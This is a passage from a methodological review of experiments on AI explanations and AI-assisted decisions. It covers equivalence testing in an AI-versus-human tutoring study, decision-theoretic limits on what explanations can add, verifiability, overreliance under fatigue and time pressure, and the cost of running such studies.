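The title of the second experiment calls the learning gains "equivalent", but the evidence for this is a p-value of 0.416. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. A large p-value means that they don't, which can happen because the difference is tiny or because the experiment is too small or noisy to detect it. A researcher who tested two people in each group would almost never find a significant difference, and by the same reasoning could call almost any two treatments equivalent.

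An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption that there is no difference. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large in one direction or the other. The researcher can then test this assumption by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking whether it lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

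Suppose we count the algebra hints as equivalent if their effects differ by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. With 86 people in one group and 98 in the other, the standard interval extends about 0.24 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, so the hints could be shown equivalent only if that difference were almost exactly zero. The whole experiment had 274 people, but even if the hints had identical effects, a researcher would need about 275 in each group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

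The equivalence margin matters as much as the number of participants, because a wide enough margin makes even large differences count as equivalence. Researchers should set it before seeing the results, based on how much benefit they are willing to lose. A significance test and an equivalence test can also both come out positive. In a huge experiment, a difference of a tenth of a point might be statistically significant but far too small to matter.

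### An hour of tutoring

Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) did test for equivalence in *StudentBench*. They recruited students in summer 2026 through Handshake, the platform whose AI division ran and funded the study, and analysed data from 2,383 of them. Each student took a 27-question practice test for the GRE, the US graduate school admission exam, in either mathematics or verbal reasoning. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, an expert human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. The human tutors had written GRE questions professionally or taught for the exam for at least five years. The AI tutors were 13 combinations of models and settings, including small open models as well as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

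After adjustment for starting scores, students gained 14.9 points with human tutors and 7.8 points with the videos. The AI groups gained 12.1 to 16.0 points. For the main comparison, Northcutt and colleagues pooled the AI tutors and used a margin of 0.25 standard deviations, or about 4 points.

| Test | AI gain minus human gain | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | Yes |
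| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | No |
| Both combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | Yes |

The interval for verbal reasoning extends beyond the margin, so students with an AI tutor could have lost more than the allowed amount. It also lies entirely below zero, which is weak evidence that the human tutors taught the subject better. The combined result looks closer partly because a small AI advantage in mathematics offsets the disadvantage in verbal reasoning. For a student who needs help with vocabulary, the verbal result is more relevant.

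The margin is also generous. Human tutoring added about 7 points to what students gained from the videos, so an AI tutor that was 4 points worse would fall just within the margin while providing less than half of that benefit. The combined interval rules out a loss that large, since even at its lower end the AI tutors would provide roughly 70% of the human tutors' benefit.

That interval may be too narrow, because the method behind it can underestimate uncertainty when there are few independent groups. There were 2,139 sessions with AI tutors but only 140 with human tutors, and the same few people taught those 140. When the researchers linked sessions that shared a tutor or a student, 102 of the 140 formed a single group. This left only 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information there is for estimating the uncertainty. Allowing for shared tutors usually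 widens an interval, but the published one, at 1.6 points on either side, is narrower than the 2 points or slightly more that one would get by treating every session as independent.

Northcutt and colleagues found that the result held when they left out students who took both tests, and when they left out each human tutor in turn. But another analysis, which allowed for students sharing tutors but did not adjust for starting scores, did not establish equivalence in either subject. The researchers had also excluded 186 AI sessions in which students hardly took part, which could have made the AI tutors look better than they were. Putting nearly all of these sessions back barely changed the combined difference, from −0.58 to −0.43 points. The AI tutors probably came close to the human tutors overall, but nine human tutors per subject are too few to say much about expert tutors in general.

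The cost difference is much clearer. An hour with Gemma 4 31B, the cheapest model in the study, cost 6.7 cents in computing, or about half a cent per point of average gain. A human tutor at $75 an hour cost $4.81 per point, 918 times as much. The $75 is one company's advertised price from 2018, not what the tutors in the study earned, and the 6.7 cents leaves out the cost of building and running the website. Both per-point costs are based on the full gain, including the points that students also gained by watching unrelated videos. Counting only the gain beyond that raises the cost to about 1.3 cents per point for Gemma and $10.60 for a human tutor, still a ratio of more than 800.

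Gemma was one of six AI tutors, out of twelve tested, that individually passed the equivalence test against the human tutors. It passed narrowly (p = 0.044), and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. The interval for its difference from the human tutors ran from −3.93 to 1.75 points, so anyone choosing Gemma because of this result should be willing to accept a possible loss of nearly 4 points in exchange for the lower price.

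These results don't show that the AI tutors explained things as well as the human tutors, because tutoring involves much more than explaining. The tutors in this study also looked at each student's mistakes, decided what to cover, set practice problems and asked questions. The human tutors worked by video, where they could hear a student hesitate, while the AI tutors used typed chat. Tutors who were weaker at explaining could have made up for it in other parts of the job.

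Practice alone might account for much of the benefit. In mathematics, students who solved ten more practice problems correctly on the first attempt gained 5.6 points more, though these may have been the students who were learning fastest. No group practiced without a tutor, so the study can't separate the effect of tutoring from the effect of an hour's practice. To compare the explanations, a researcher would have to give everyone the same problems and change only the explanations, as in the algebra experiments, but with several hundred learners in each group.

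## How much an explanation could have helped

When an explanation makes no measurable difference, it may have been a poor explanation, or the participants may have had little to gain from any explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) proposes a way to tell these cases apart, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) presented a revised version at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Both versions use decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to calculate how much better anyone could have done on the task.

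### Three quantities

To do the calculation, the researcher has to define the task precisely by listing the possible outcomes (the patient has pneumonia or doesn't), the choices open to participants, and the score for each combination of choice and outcome. The researcher also needs cases with known outcomes to estimate how often each outcome occurs with each kind of input.

The standard of comparison is an imaginary ideal reasoner who knows all these frequencies and always makes the choice with the highest expected score. R(V) is the ideal reasoner's average score after seeing the information V. With X for the input, A for the answers people give on their own and ∅ for no information about the individual case, the three quantities are:

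| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(X) − R(∅) | The best possible gain over guessing from base rates |
| Human-complementary value | R(X and A) − R(A) | The part of that gain that people's own answers don't already capture |
| Behavioural value | Participants' score with the explanation − their score without it | The measured effect of showing the explanation |

Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are healthy. Someone who knows only this will call every patient healthy and be right 60% of the time. Even with ideal use of the X-rays, a doctor would be right only 90% of the time, because some healthy and some ill patients have X-rays that look the same. Doctors score 80% without the explanation and 82% with it.

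The theoretic value is 30 points, and the doctors already gain 20 of them. The explanation adds 2 of the remaining 10, so a better one might add much more. If ideal use of the X-rays gave only 83%, the same 2 points would be most of what any explanation could add.

The 10-point figure depends on two simplifying assumptions, that the doctors' answers contain nothing useful that the X-rays lack and that an ideal reasoner who saw only those answers would also score 80%. R(A) is the ideal reasoner's score, which can be higher than people's actual accuracy. For example, participants who answered by tossing a coin would score 50%, but an ideal reasoner would ignore their answers, call everyone healthy and score 60%. Those participants could gain 10 points just by learning the base rate, so the measured effect of an explanation can exceed the human-complementary value, and even the theoretic value.

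In an example from Hullman and colleagues that uses real house prices, knowing a house's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced the ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. When the ideal reasoner already had people's own price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points. The estimates alone must therefore have reduced the error by at least 15 points.

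The result also depends on the scoring. In another of their examples, a doctor loses 100 points for an unnecessary biopsy, 10 for doing no biopsy, and none for a biopsy that finds disease. With these scores, the doctor should order a biopsy only if the chance of disease is above 90%. An explanation that correctly raises the doctor's estimate from 30% to 80% improves the doctor's beliefs but has no value for this decision. When researchers are unsure how to score a task, Hullman and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with many scoring rules and reporting the lowest value.

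Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* advises researchers to calculate the first two quantities before they recruit anyone to use the explanation, and to look for another task if either is small. Calculating the human-complementary value requires some people's unaided answers, but collecting these is cheaper than running a full experiment.

### Why an ideal reasoner learns nothing from most explanations

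Many explanation methods are fixed calculations that take the input and the model's prediction and produce, for example, a list of the most important features. So an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from seeing the explanation.

Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia. The program predicts pneumonia for all of these X-rays and always highlights the lower left lung. The ideal reasoner knows the 70% figure before seeing the highlighting. Since the highlighting is the same on every X-ray of this kind, it doesn't help the reasoner tell which patients have pneumonia, and the reasoner's estimate for each patient stays at 70%.

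In symbols, if the explanation z is a function of the input x and the prediction ŷ, the probability of each outcome s is the same with and without z:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

An ideal reasoner's best choice and expected score are therefore the same with or without the explanation. The prediction adds nothing either, because the model calculated it from the input. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which states that processing information can never make it more useful to an ideal reasoner. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman points out that the upper limit on performance therefore depends on the task, not the explanation method.

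Such explanations can therefore help only people who use the input imperfectly, which in practice means everyone. The ideal reasoner already knows how every kind of X-ray relates to disease, and would learn nothing from a medical textbook either. So the proof is not an argument against showing explanations to doctors, but it does mean that anyone who proposes an explanation method should be able to name the human shortcoming it is meant to correct.

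Hullman and colleagues describe two such shortcomings. Some people extract too little from the input, and an explanation can point them to what they missed. Others have the right information but choose inconsistently. An explanation can help them judge how likely the prediction is to be right, because they can compare the features the model relied on with what they know about the subject. People who know nothing about the subject can't make this comparison, so they need to be told explicitly how likely the prediction is to be right.

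### Explanations from people who know more

The proof assumes that the same input and prediction always produce the same explanation. Human-written explanations don't meet this condition, since two radiologists will describe the same X-ray differently. But differences in wording that are unrelated to whether the patient is ill give the ideal reasoner no new information. General medical knowledge doesn't either. A remark that this kind of clouding usually means pneumonia could help a student a great deal, but the ideal reasoner already knows how often it does.

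The result no longer holds when the radiologist writing the reasons knows something about the patient that the X-ray doesn't show, such as a week of fever. Suppose an ideal reasoner would score 90% with the X-ray alone and 95% with the X-ray and the radiologist's reasons. The reasons then add 5 points even for an ideal reasoner, and they raise the limit for everyone else too. Hullman and colleagues apply their upper limit only where people have no information beyond the input. For other tasks, a researcher could count the written reasons as additional information and recalculate the limit.

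A writer who knows the right answer causes a similar problem, because the explanation may reveal the answer. A researcher should check whether the human writers simply knew more than the model before concluding that they explain better.

When experts add information to a model's predictions, it can be hard to tell whether they know something that isn't in the model's input or are reading that input better. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, compared radiologists' reports on chest X-rays with the predictions of five image models. The task was to predict the results of blood tests for heart problems. The reports contained useful information that each model's predictions lacked. But the comparison was with the predictions, not with everything in the image, so the radiologists may just have noticed things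 in the X-rays that the models missed.

### Fake hotel reviews and beer reviews again

Hullman and colleagues reanalysed two of the experiments described earlier. In Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews, real highlighting raised accuracy by about 10 points and random highlighting by about 7.

Half of the reviews were fake, so guessing from base rates gives 50% accuracy. The AI was right 87% of the time using only the text, so an ideal reader of the same text would be right at least that often. The theoretic value is therefore at least 37 percentage points. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, so they captured only 1.1 of those points.

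The behavioural value of the real highlighting includes the 7-point placebo effect, so the content of the highlighting accounts for only about 3 points. People who saw only the AI's verdict scored about 25 points below the AI. They could have closed that gap by copying the AI's verdicts, so a large potential gain doesn't mean that people need an explanation to achieve it.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. The reanalysis found that explanations could have improved their scores only slightly, and the expert's explanations had no measurable effect. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence already scored 89%, so an explanation could have added at most 11 points. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence against these explanations, which might have helped on a task with more room for improvement.

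The calculated limits are only estimates. No two reviews are the same, so a reasoner who memorised the outcome for each one would seem perfect. To avoid this, Hullman and colleagues group similar reviews, treat each group as one input, and check that the ideal reasoner does about as well on reviews left out of the calculation. However, grouping discards detail, and they warn that people who see the full inputs could in theory beat the estimated limit. Participants in both experiments had read the full reviews, so the true limits may be higher than the estimates. This matters most for the sentiment task, where the argument depends on the limit being low.

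Guo and colleagues used the same approach on an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. They calculated the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the people's answers, the AI's predictions and seven visible features of each video, such as a flickering face. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of this potential gain and the people's own answers about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their answers still contained only about 30%. They made poor use of the predictions, so a better explanation might have helped.

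### Pointing people to what they missed

If an explanation helps by correcting human shortcomings, it should help most when it focuses on what people miss. Guo and colleagues tested this with 421 people, who each guessed the prices of 12 houses and then revised their guesses after seeing an AI's estimates. Participants saw six facts about each house. The researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" on altered scales, so that people would have trouble interpreting them.

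One AI used all six facts, with noise added to make it less accurate. The other used only the four facts that people could understand. The two were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the first AI's estimates could improve an ideal reading of people's guesses by 4.6 points, compared with 2.0 points for the second.

Some participants saw only the AI's estimate. Others also saw how much each fact had raised or lowered it, as calculated by SHAP. A third group saw the SHAP figures with highlighting on the facts that gave the AI the most information that was missing from people's own guesses. With the first AI, people's average error fell by 6.0 points without an explanation and 5.9 points with SHAP, so SHAP alone made almost no difference. With the highlighting added, the error fell by 6.9 points.

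Guo and colleagues also conclude that the AI with more to offer improved people's guesses more. Across the three groups, error fell by an average of 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. But people who saw highlighting with the second AI improved by only 5.3 points, so the other two groups must have averaged about 6.3, slightly more than the matching groups with the first AI. The first AI's advantage therefore came entirely from the highlighting group.

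All of these improvements are larger than the 4.6 points an ideal reasoner could gain from the first AI. That is possible because people's raw guesses can contain consistent errors, such as guessing too high, which an ideal reasoner would correct without any AI. Everyone was also guessing for the second time, which may have helped. Guo and colleagues created the gap in people's knowledge by disguising two facts, and they call the experiment a proof of concept. In real work, a researcher would first have to find out what people miss.

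### What participants have to know before anyone can fault their decisions

An ideal reasoner is a fair standard only if participants had the information they needed to meet it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers who want to call participants' decisions biased must tell participants the possible outcomes, the available choices, how the researchers will score each combination of choice and outcome, and enough about how the information shown relates to the outcomes to work out the best choice.

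They illustrate this with an invented study of 500 people who decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed and gives its confidence, and some participants also see an explanation. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are delayed. Those with explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and the study's researchers conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

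Hullman, Kale and Hartline reject this conclusion because participants could not have worked out when to follow the AI. Its confidence score doesn't account for whether it predicted a delay or an on-time flight. Among flights with a score of 80%, the on-time predictions might be right 90% of the time, and the less common delay predictions only 60%. Participants would need a separate figure for each kind of prediction.

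The scoring rule matters just as much. In one version of the example, participants gain 50 cents for booking a flight that is on time and lose a dollar for booking one that is delayed. If they decline, they lose 50 cents if the flight is on time and gain 80 cents if it is delayed. With these payments, they should decline any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. Someone who declines a flight with a 40% chance of delay has made the right choice, but a researcher who counts correct predictions would mark it as a mistake 60% of the time.

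When participants have all the necessary information, a researcher can look for the source of their errors. Participants may misunderstand the instructions, start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, give the AI's prediction too much or too little weight, or judge the chances correctly but still choose badly. Highlighting might help people who misread the display, but it won't correct a wrong idea of how common delays are.

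Few published studies meet this standard. Hullman, Kale and Hartline examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. Their requirements applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 (26%) gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in only some. Another four reported too little detail to tell whether they did. Only seven of the 39 clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers.

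These failings don't invalidate comparisons between randomly assigned conditions, but the researchers can't conclude that participants in the less accurate condition made bad decisions given what they knew.

The standard may seem too strict for experts, whose job is to bring their own knowledge to a case. Hullman, Kale and Hartline reply that if participants draw on their own knowledge, the researcher is also grading how well their prior beliefs match the data, usually without saying so. They propose recording each participant's own answer first and treating the task as a choice between that answer and the AI's. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets its upper limit this way, as the score of an ideal reasoner who can only choose between the two answers.

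### Whether people must be able to check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In their account, explanations so often fail because most tasks don't allow this, whatever the explanation.

Fok and Weld's model case is a maze. The AI says there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can quickly follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People can then accept the AI's correct paths and spend their time on the mazes it gets wrong. Even a poor AI is useful under these conditions. In one of their examples, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, the person accepts the correct 10% and solves the rest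 alone, for a total accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't help much, and Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Even in the original maze, a path that runs into a wall shows only that this path fails, since another could work. Highlighted words in a film review help even less. The AI might highlight praise for the special effects in a review that ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader would have to read the whole review to find out.

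Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the AI's advice and confidence produced the same benefit without an explanation. Two of the three come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, whose paper Fok and Weld co-wrote.

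The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves and don't report doing so without knowing the results. The five successes also came from mazes and questions with definite answers, so the type of task could account for them just as well as the type of explanation.

Hullman and colleagues accept the argument only for people who know nothing about the subject. If an explanation shows that an AI lowered its estimate of a house's price because the house has no fireplace, an estate agent can't use it to verify the price. But an agent who knows that local buyers don't care about fireplaces has good reason to trust the estimate less.

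The disagreement is partly about what counts as helping. Fok and Weld's main claim concerns complementary performance, while Hullman and colleagues count any improvement in people's decisions. Fok and Weld also treat verification as a matter of degree, and accept that an explanation can help by exposing an obvious fault, such as a cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. If every clue that an answer may be wrong counts as partial verification, then the estate agent is also verifying, and little disagreement remains.

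The house-price experiment is evidence against the stronger claim that explanations are useful only if they let people check the answer. Nobody could confirm a price from the highlighted facts, yet people who saw them with the first AI improved more than people who saw no explanation. The highlighting probably did more than make people trust any AI, because it had no such benefit with the second one. But Guo and colleagues measured how much people improved on their first guesses. The claim about complementary performance requires people with the AI to beat the AI alone, and this measure doesn't show whether they did.

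The two accounts also differ on how much explanations can help people predict uncertain outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody can verify such a prediction when it is made, so Fok and Weld expect explanations to help little. Hullman and colleagues would first calculate how much better an ideal reasoner could do with the available facts than people do now. If that gap is large, an explanation could still help, even though some errors are unavoidable. A researcher could test this by choosing an uncertain task with a large gap and comparing how well people do when they see the AI's advice and confidence with and without an explanation.

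## Time, money and substitutes for participants

A doctor may not want an explanation that improves a diagnosis slightly but takes five minutes to read. Many researchers therefore record how long participants take as well as how often they are right. Time can also distort an experiment, because tired or hurried people use explanations differently. It also accounts for much of an experiment's cost.

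### What slows people down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured how the form of an explanation affects the time people need to use it. Participants saw a few facts about an alien, a recommended meal or medicine, and a list of if-then rules that supposedly explained the recommendation. They judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Because the aliens were fictional, participants could not rely on prior knowledge of what they eat. The researchers wrote the rules themselves so that they could change one feature of them at a time.

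The researchers ran six experiments with 100 online participants each, three about food and three about medicine. They excluded 148 of the 600 participants, mostly for failing the practice questions, which left 452. They recorded each person's accuracy, response time and rating of each explanation from 1 to 10. They told participants to put accuracy first and speed second.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the six experiments with 900 people and kept 367 of them. They also added two kinds of question, one asking participants to predict the recommendation from the rules, and the other asking whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation was right.

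| Change to the rules | Extra seconds in 2018 (food / medicine) | Extra seconds in 2019 (food / medicine) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Defining the concepts on separate lines | 15.3 / 11.8 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

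New concepts slowed people considerably in both studies. For example, one rule might define an alien who is coughing or checking the news as "windy", and other rules might then specify what windy aliens eat. People were faster when the rules spelled out "coughing or checking the news" each time, although both teams had expected definitions to save time. A separate definition sends the reader to another line, which may make the rules harder to scan. Repeating the same conditions in several rules had a small effect in 2018 and no significant effect in 2019. The time added by an extra line fell by about two-thirds between the studies, so the figures roughly indicate which changes matter most but are a poor basis for predicting reading times.

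Response times also depended on the kind of question. In a 2019 study, participants took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Researchers who compare response times across studies therefore have to check that participants were doing the same task.

A fast answer can mean that the explanation was clear or that the participant didn't read it. Slow answers are just as hard to interpret. In the 2018 experiment on medicine, longer lists of rules made people slower and less accurate, but additional concepts made them slower and slightly more accurate. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some difficult material makes people think more carefully. The 2019 experiments found no significant effect of the rules' form on accuracy, so the gain from extra concepts may have been due to chance.

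Both teams analysed response times only for correct answers, which excludes some careless answers. But someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so many quick guesses would remain. Time is easier to interpret alongside accuracy. When people answer faster with an explanation, it probably made the task easier if they are at least as accurate, but they may have skipped the checking if they make more mistakes.

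Participants also gave lower ratings to explanations that took longer to use. Lage and colleagues warn that the lower ratings may have little to do with clarity, because online workers paid a fixed sum per task earn more per hour when they finish sooner.

### Tired and hurried participants

Experiments on AI advice often ask each participant for 20 to 50 decisions in a row. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues suspected that such long series make people careless and so cause some of the reported overreliance. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from a list of five, with the help of a model's prediction. About half of the participants also saw the words most important to the prediction according to LIME. Each block of five biographies contained one wrong prediction, so the researchers could measure overreliance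 ten times during the series.

In three of the four groups, the share of people who accepted the wrong prediction rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. People also sped up, and those who did everything in one sitting went from about 24 seconds per biography to 10, according to the fitted trend. Practice could explain the speed, but it should not have made people accept more wrong predictions.

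Other participants did the same work in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If fatigue caused the overreliance, these participants should have overrelied less, but they did not clearly do so. Their overreliance also rose over time with explanations, and fell slightly without them. They complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have helped much. Overreliance may also have risen because people come to trust any AI more as they use it, which would happen at work too. Each group had only about a dozen people, too few to settle the question.

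Fatigue becomes a confound when one condition is more tiring than another. People who read an explanation with each of 50 cases read more than people who see only the AI's advice, and they may be careless by the end just because they are tired. A researcher who spreads the AI's errors evenly over the session, as Zhang and colleagues did, can see whether the effect of an explanation fades.

In pilot studies, Narayanan and colleagues found that asking people to answer quickly or within a time limit made them much less accurate, because they would rather give some answer than run out of time. A limit also puts long explanations at a disadvantage. If participants have 60 seconds per case and the explanation takes 30 to read, they have only 30 seconds left to look at the case. A limit makes sense in a study of emergency doctors, who face one at work, but could distort the results of a study of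 people who can normally take as long as they like.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of time pressure. Participants used lists of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, and some saw them only after giving their own answer. A fourth group got a random mixture of the three.

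In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on the screen in every other block. People who had worked with timers behaved much the same after the timers disappeared. This is another carryover effect, and it makes a within-subjects design a poor choice for studying time pressure. In the second experiment, 316 people therefore each worked for 20 minutes, either with timers or without them.

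Under time pressure, people who were immediately shown the AI's help accepted more of its wrong recommendations and answered faster than people in the other conditions. The researchers did not find this pattern when there was no time pressure. An experiment with no time limit could therefore underestimate overreliance in an emergency room. But the recommendation and the explanation always appeared together, so this study can't show whether the explanation increased or reduced overreliance.

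Without timers, people in the mixed group, who got immediate help on only some puzzles, relied on it more than people who got it on every puzzle. Researchers who show explanations on half of the cases to recruit fewer participants may therefore measure how people respond to occasional explanations, which could differ from how they respond to explanations that are always there.

### The effort of checking an answer

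Participants can save time by accepting the AI's answer without checking it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a correct answer. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier.

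They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people saw the suggestions with or without highlighted paths. The paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the paths saved little effort there. A researcher who tested only the smaller mazes would have concluded that the explanations had no effect on overreliance.

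The next two experiments changed the explanation. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. A study that pays the same for careless and careful work may therefore find that explanations don't help, because participants have little reason to read them. In the fifth experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

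These results are good evidence that overreliance depends on effort and incentives. They are weaker evidence of how often real explanations would reduce overreliance because, as Fok and Weld point out, few explanations make an answer as easy to check as a path through a maze does.

### What an experiment costs

The cost of an experiment depends mainly on how many participants it needs. To compare the average scores of two conditions, the usual formula for the number of people per condition is

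n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores and δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ.

If scores have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the researcher wants to detect a difference of 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 36 / 4, or about 142 people per condition. An experiment with four conditions (the person alone, AI advice, advice with a placebo explanation, and advice with the real one) then needs 568 people. If each takes 13 minutes and earns $3.35, about $15 an hour, the experiment takes 123 hours of their time and costs about $1,900. With doctors or other experts paid an assumed $150 an hour, it costs about $18,500.

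Because the formula divides by the square of δ, detecting half the difference takes four times as many people.

| Smallest difference to detect | People in four conditions | Hours | Online participants | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 568 | 123 | $1,900 | $18,500 |
| 1 point | 2,260 | 490 | $7,600 | $73,500 |
| 0.54 points | 7,744 | 1,678 | $25,900 | $251,700 |

The last row uses Haag's average benefit from adding an explanation to AI advice, which is 0.09 standard deviations. If explanations typically help that little, few teams can afford enough experts to measure the benefit, which is one reason so many expert studies find no significant difference.

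Even the first row is optimistic, because a standard deviation of 6 points requires many questions per person. If everyone has a 75% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 9.7 points on a 20-question test and 6.1 points on a 50-question test. With 20 questions, the researcher would need at least 368 people per condition to detect a 2-point difference.

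Excluding participants raises the cost. In 2019, Lage and colleagues kept only 41% of the people they recruited. At that rate, a researcher would have to recruit almost 1,400 people to end up with 568, and paying them all in full would cost about $4,700. The totals also leave out the recruitment website's fees and the researchers' own time. Actual pay also varies between studies. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid $4 for an estimated 20 minutes, while Zhang and colleagues gave €10 vouchers for work that took 22.5 minutes on average.

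### Ways to spend less

The cheapest way to save time and money is to calculate beforehand whether any explanation could help much with the task, and to choose another task if it couldn't. After that, a pilot with a few people can reveal confusing instructions and show how long the task takes. Narayanan and colleagues used pilots to choose the screen layout, and found that people followed the reasoning more easily as a list of rules than as paragraphs. Vasconcelos and colleagues had six online workers try each maze, then dropped small mazes that anyone got wrong and larger ones that everyone got right.

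A pilot is a poor way to estimate the effect of an explanation, though. With 20 people per condition and a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two groups has a standard error of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the 2-point effect in the example. A researcher who plans the main experiment around a large effect in the pilot will often recruit too few people. A pilot gives a more reliable estimate of σ.

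The researcher can also ask each person more questions, which reduces the influence of luck on each score but not the differences in skill between people. In the table below, skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, average accuracy is 75%, and the researcher again wants to detect a difference of 2 points. Instructions take three minutes and each question takes 30 seconds.

| Questions per person | People per condition | Minutes per person | Total hours per condition |
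|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 833 | 8 | 111 |
| 20 | 466 | 13 | 101 |
| 40 | 282 | 23 | 108 |
| 80 | 190 | 43 | 136 |

A researcher who pays online workers by the hour would do best with about 20 questions per worker. If participants are hard to find, as radiologists are, 80 questions may be better, because that cuts the number of people needed by more than half. But the calculation depends on people working as carefully on the last question as on the first, which is doubtful after 43 minutes.

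Shortening the task to save money is worthwhile only if people still have time to use the explanation. Cutting a patient's description from a page to a paragraph might save two minutes per case, but it might also remove the details the explanation is about.

Some researchers save money by reusing participants from an earlier experiment as a comparison group. Vasconcelos and colleagues recruited 170 new people for the written paths and compared them with the 170 from the first experiment who had seen highlighted paths. This halved the cost, but the team did not randomly assign people to written or highlighted paths. They used the same website and entry requirements, which makes the groups more alike but can't replace random assignment.

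The largest savings come from testing fewer things. A researcher may have hundreds of models that are about equally accurate and want to know which one people can follow most easily. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, developed a way to search for that model without running a user study on each one. For each of two datasets, one about mushrooms and one about people's incomes, they trained 500 decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. They measured how easy a tree was to follow by timing people as they used it to work out its output.

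The search starts with a user study of one tree. A statistical model then predicts how long people would take with each of the other trees, assuming that trees that rely on similar features take similar times, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The researchers next test the tree with the lowest value of predicted time minus uncertainty, which may be chosen because its predicted time is short or because the prediction is uncertain. They add the new result and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

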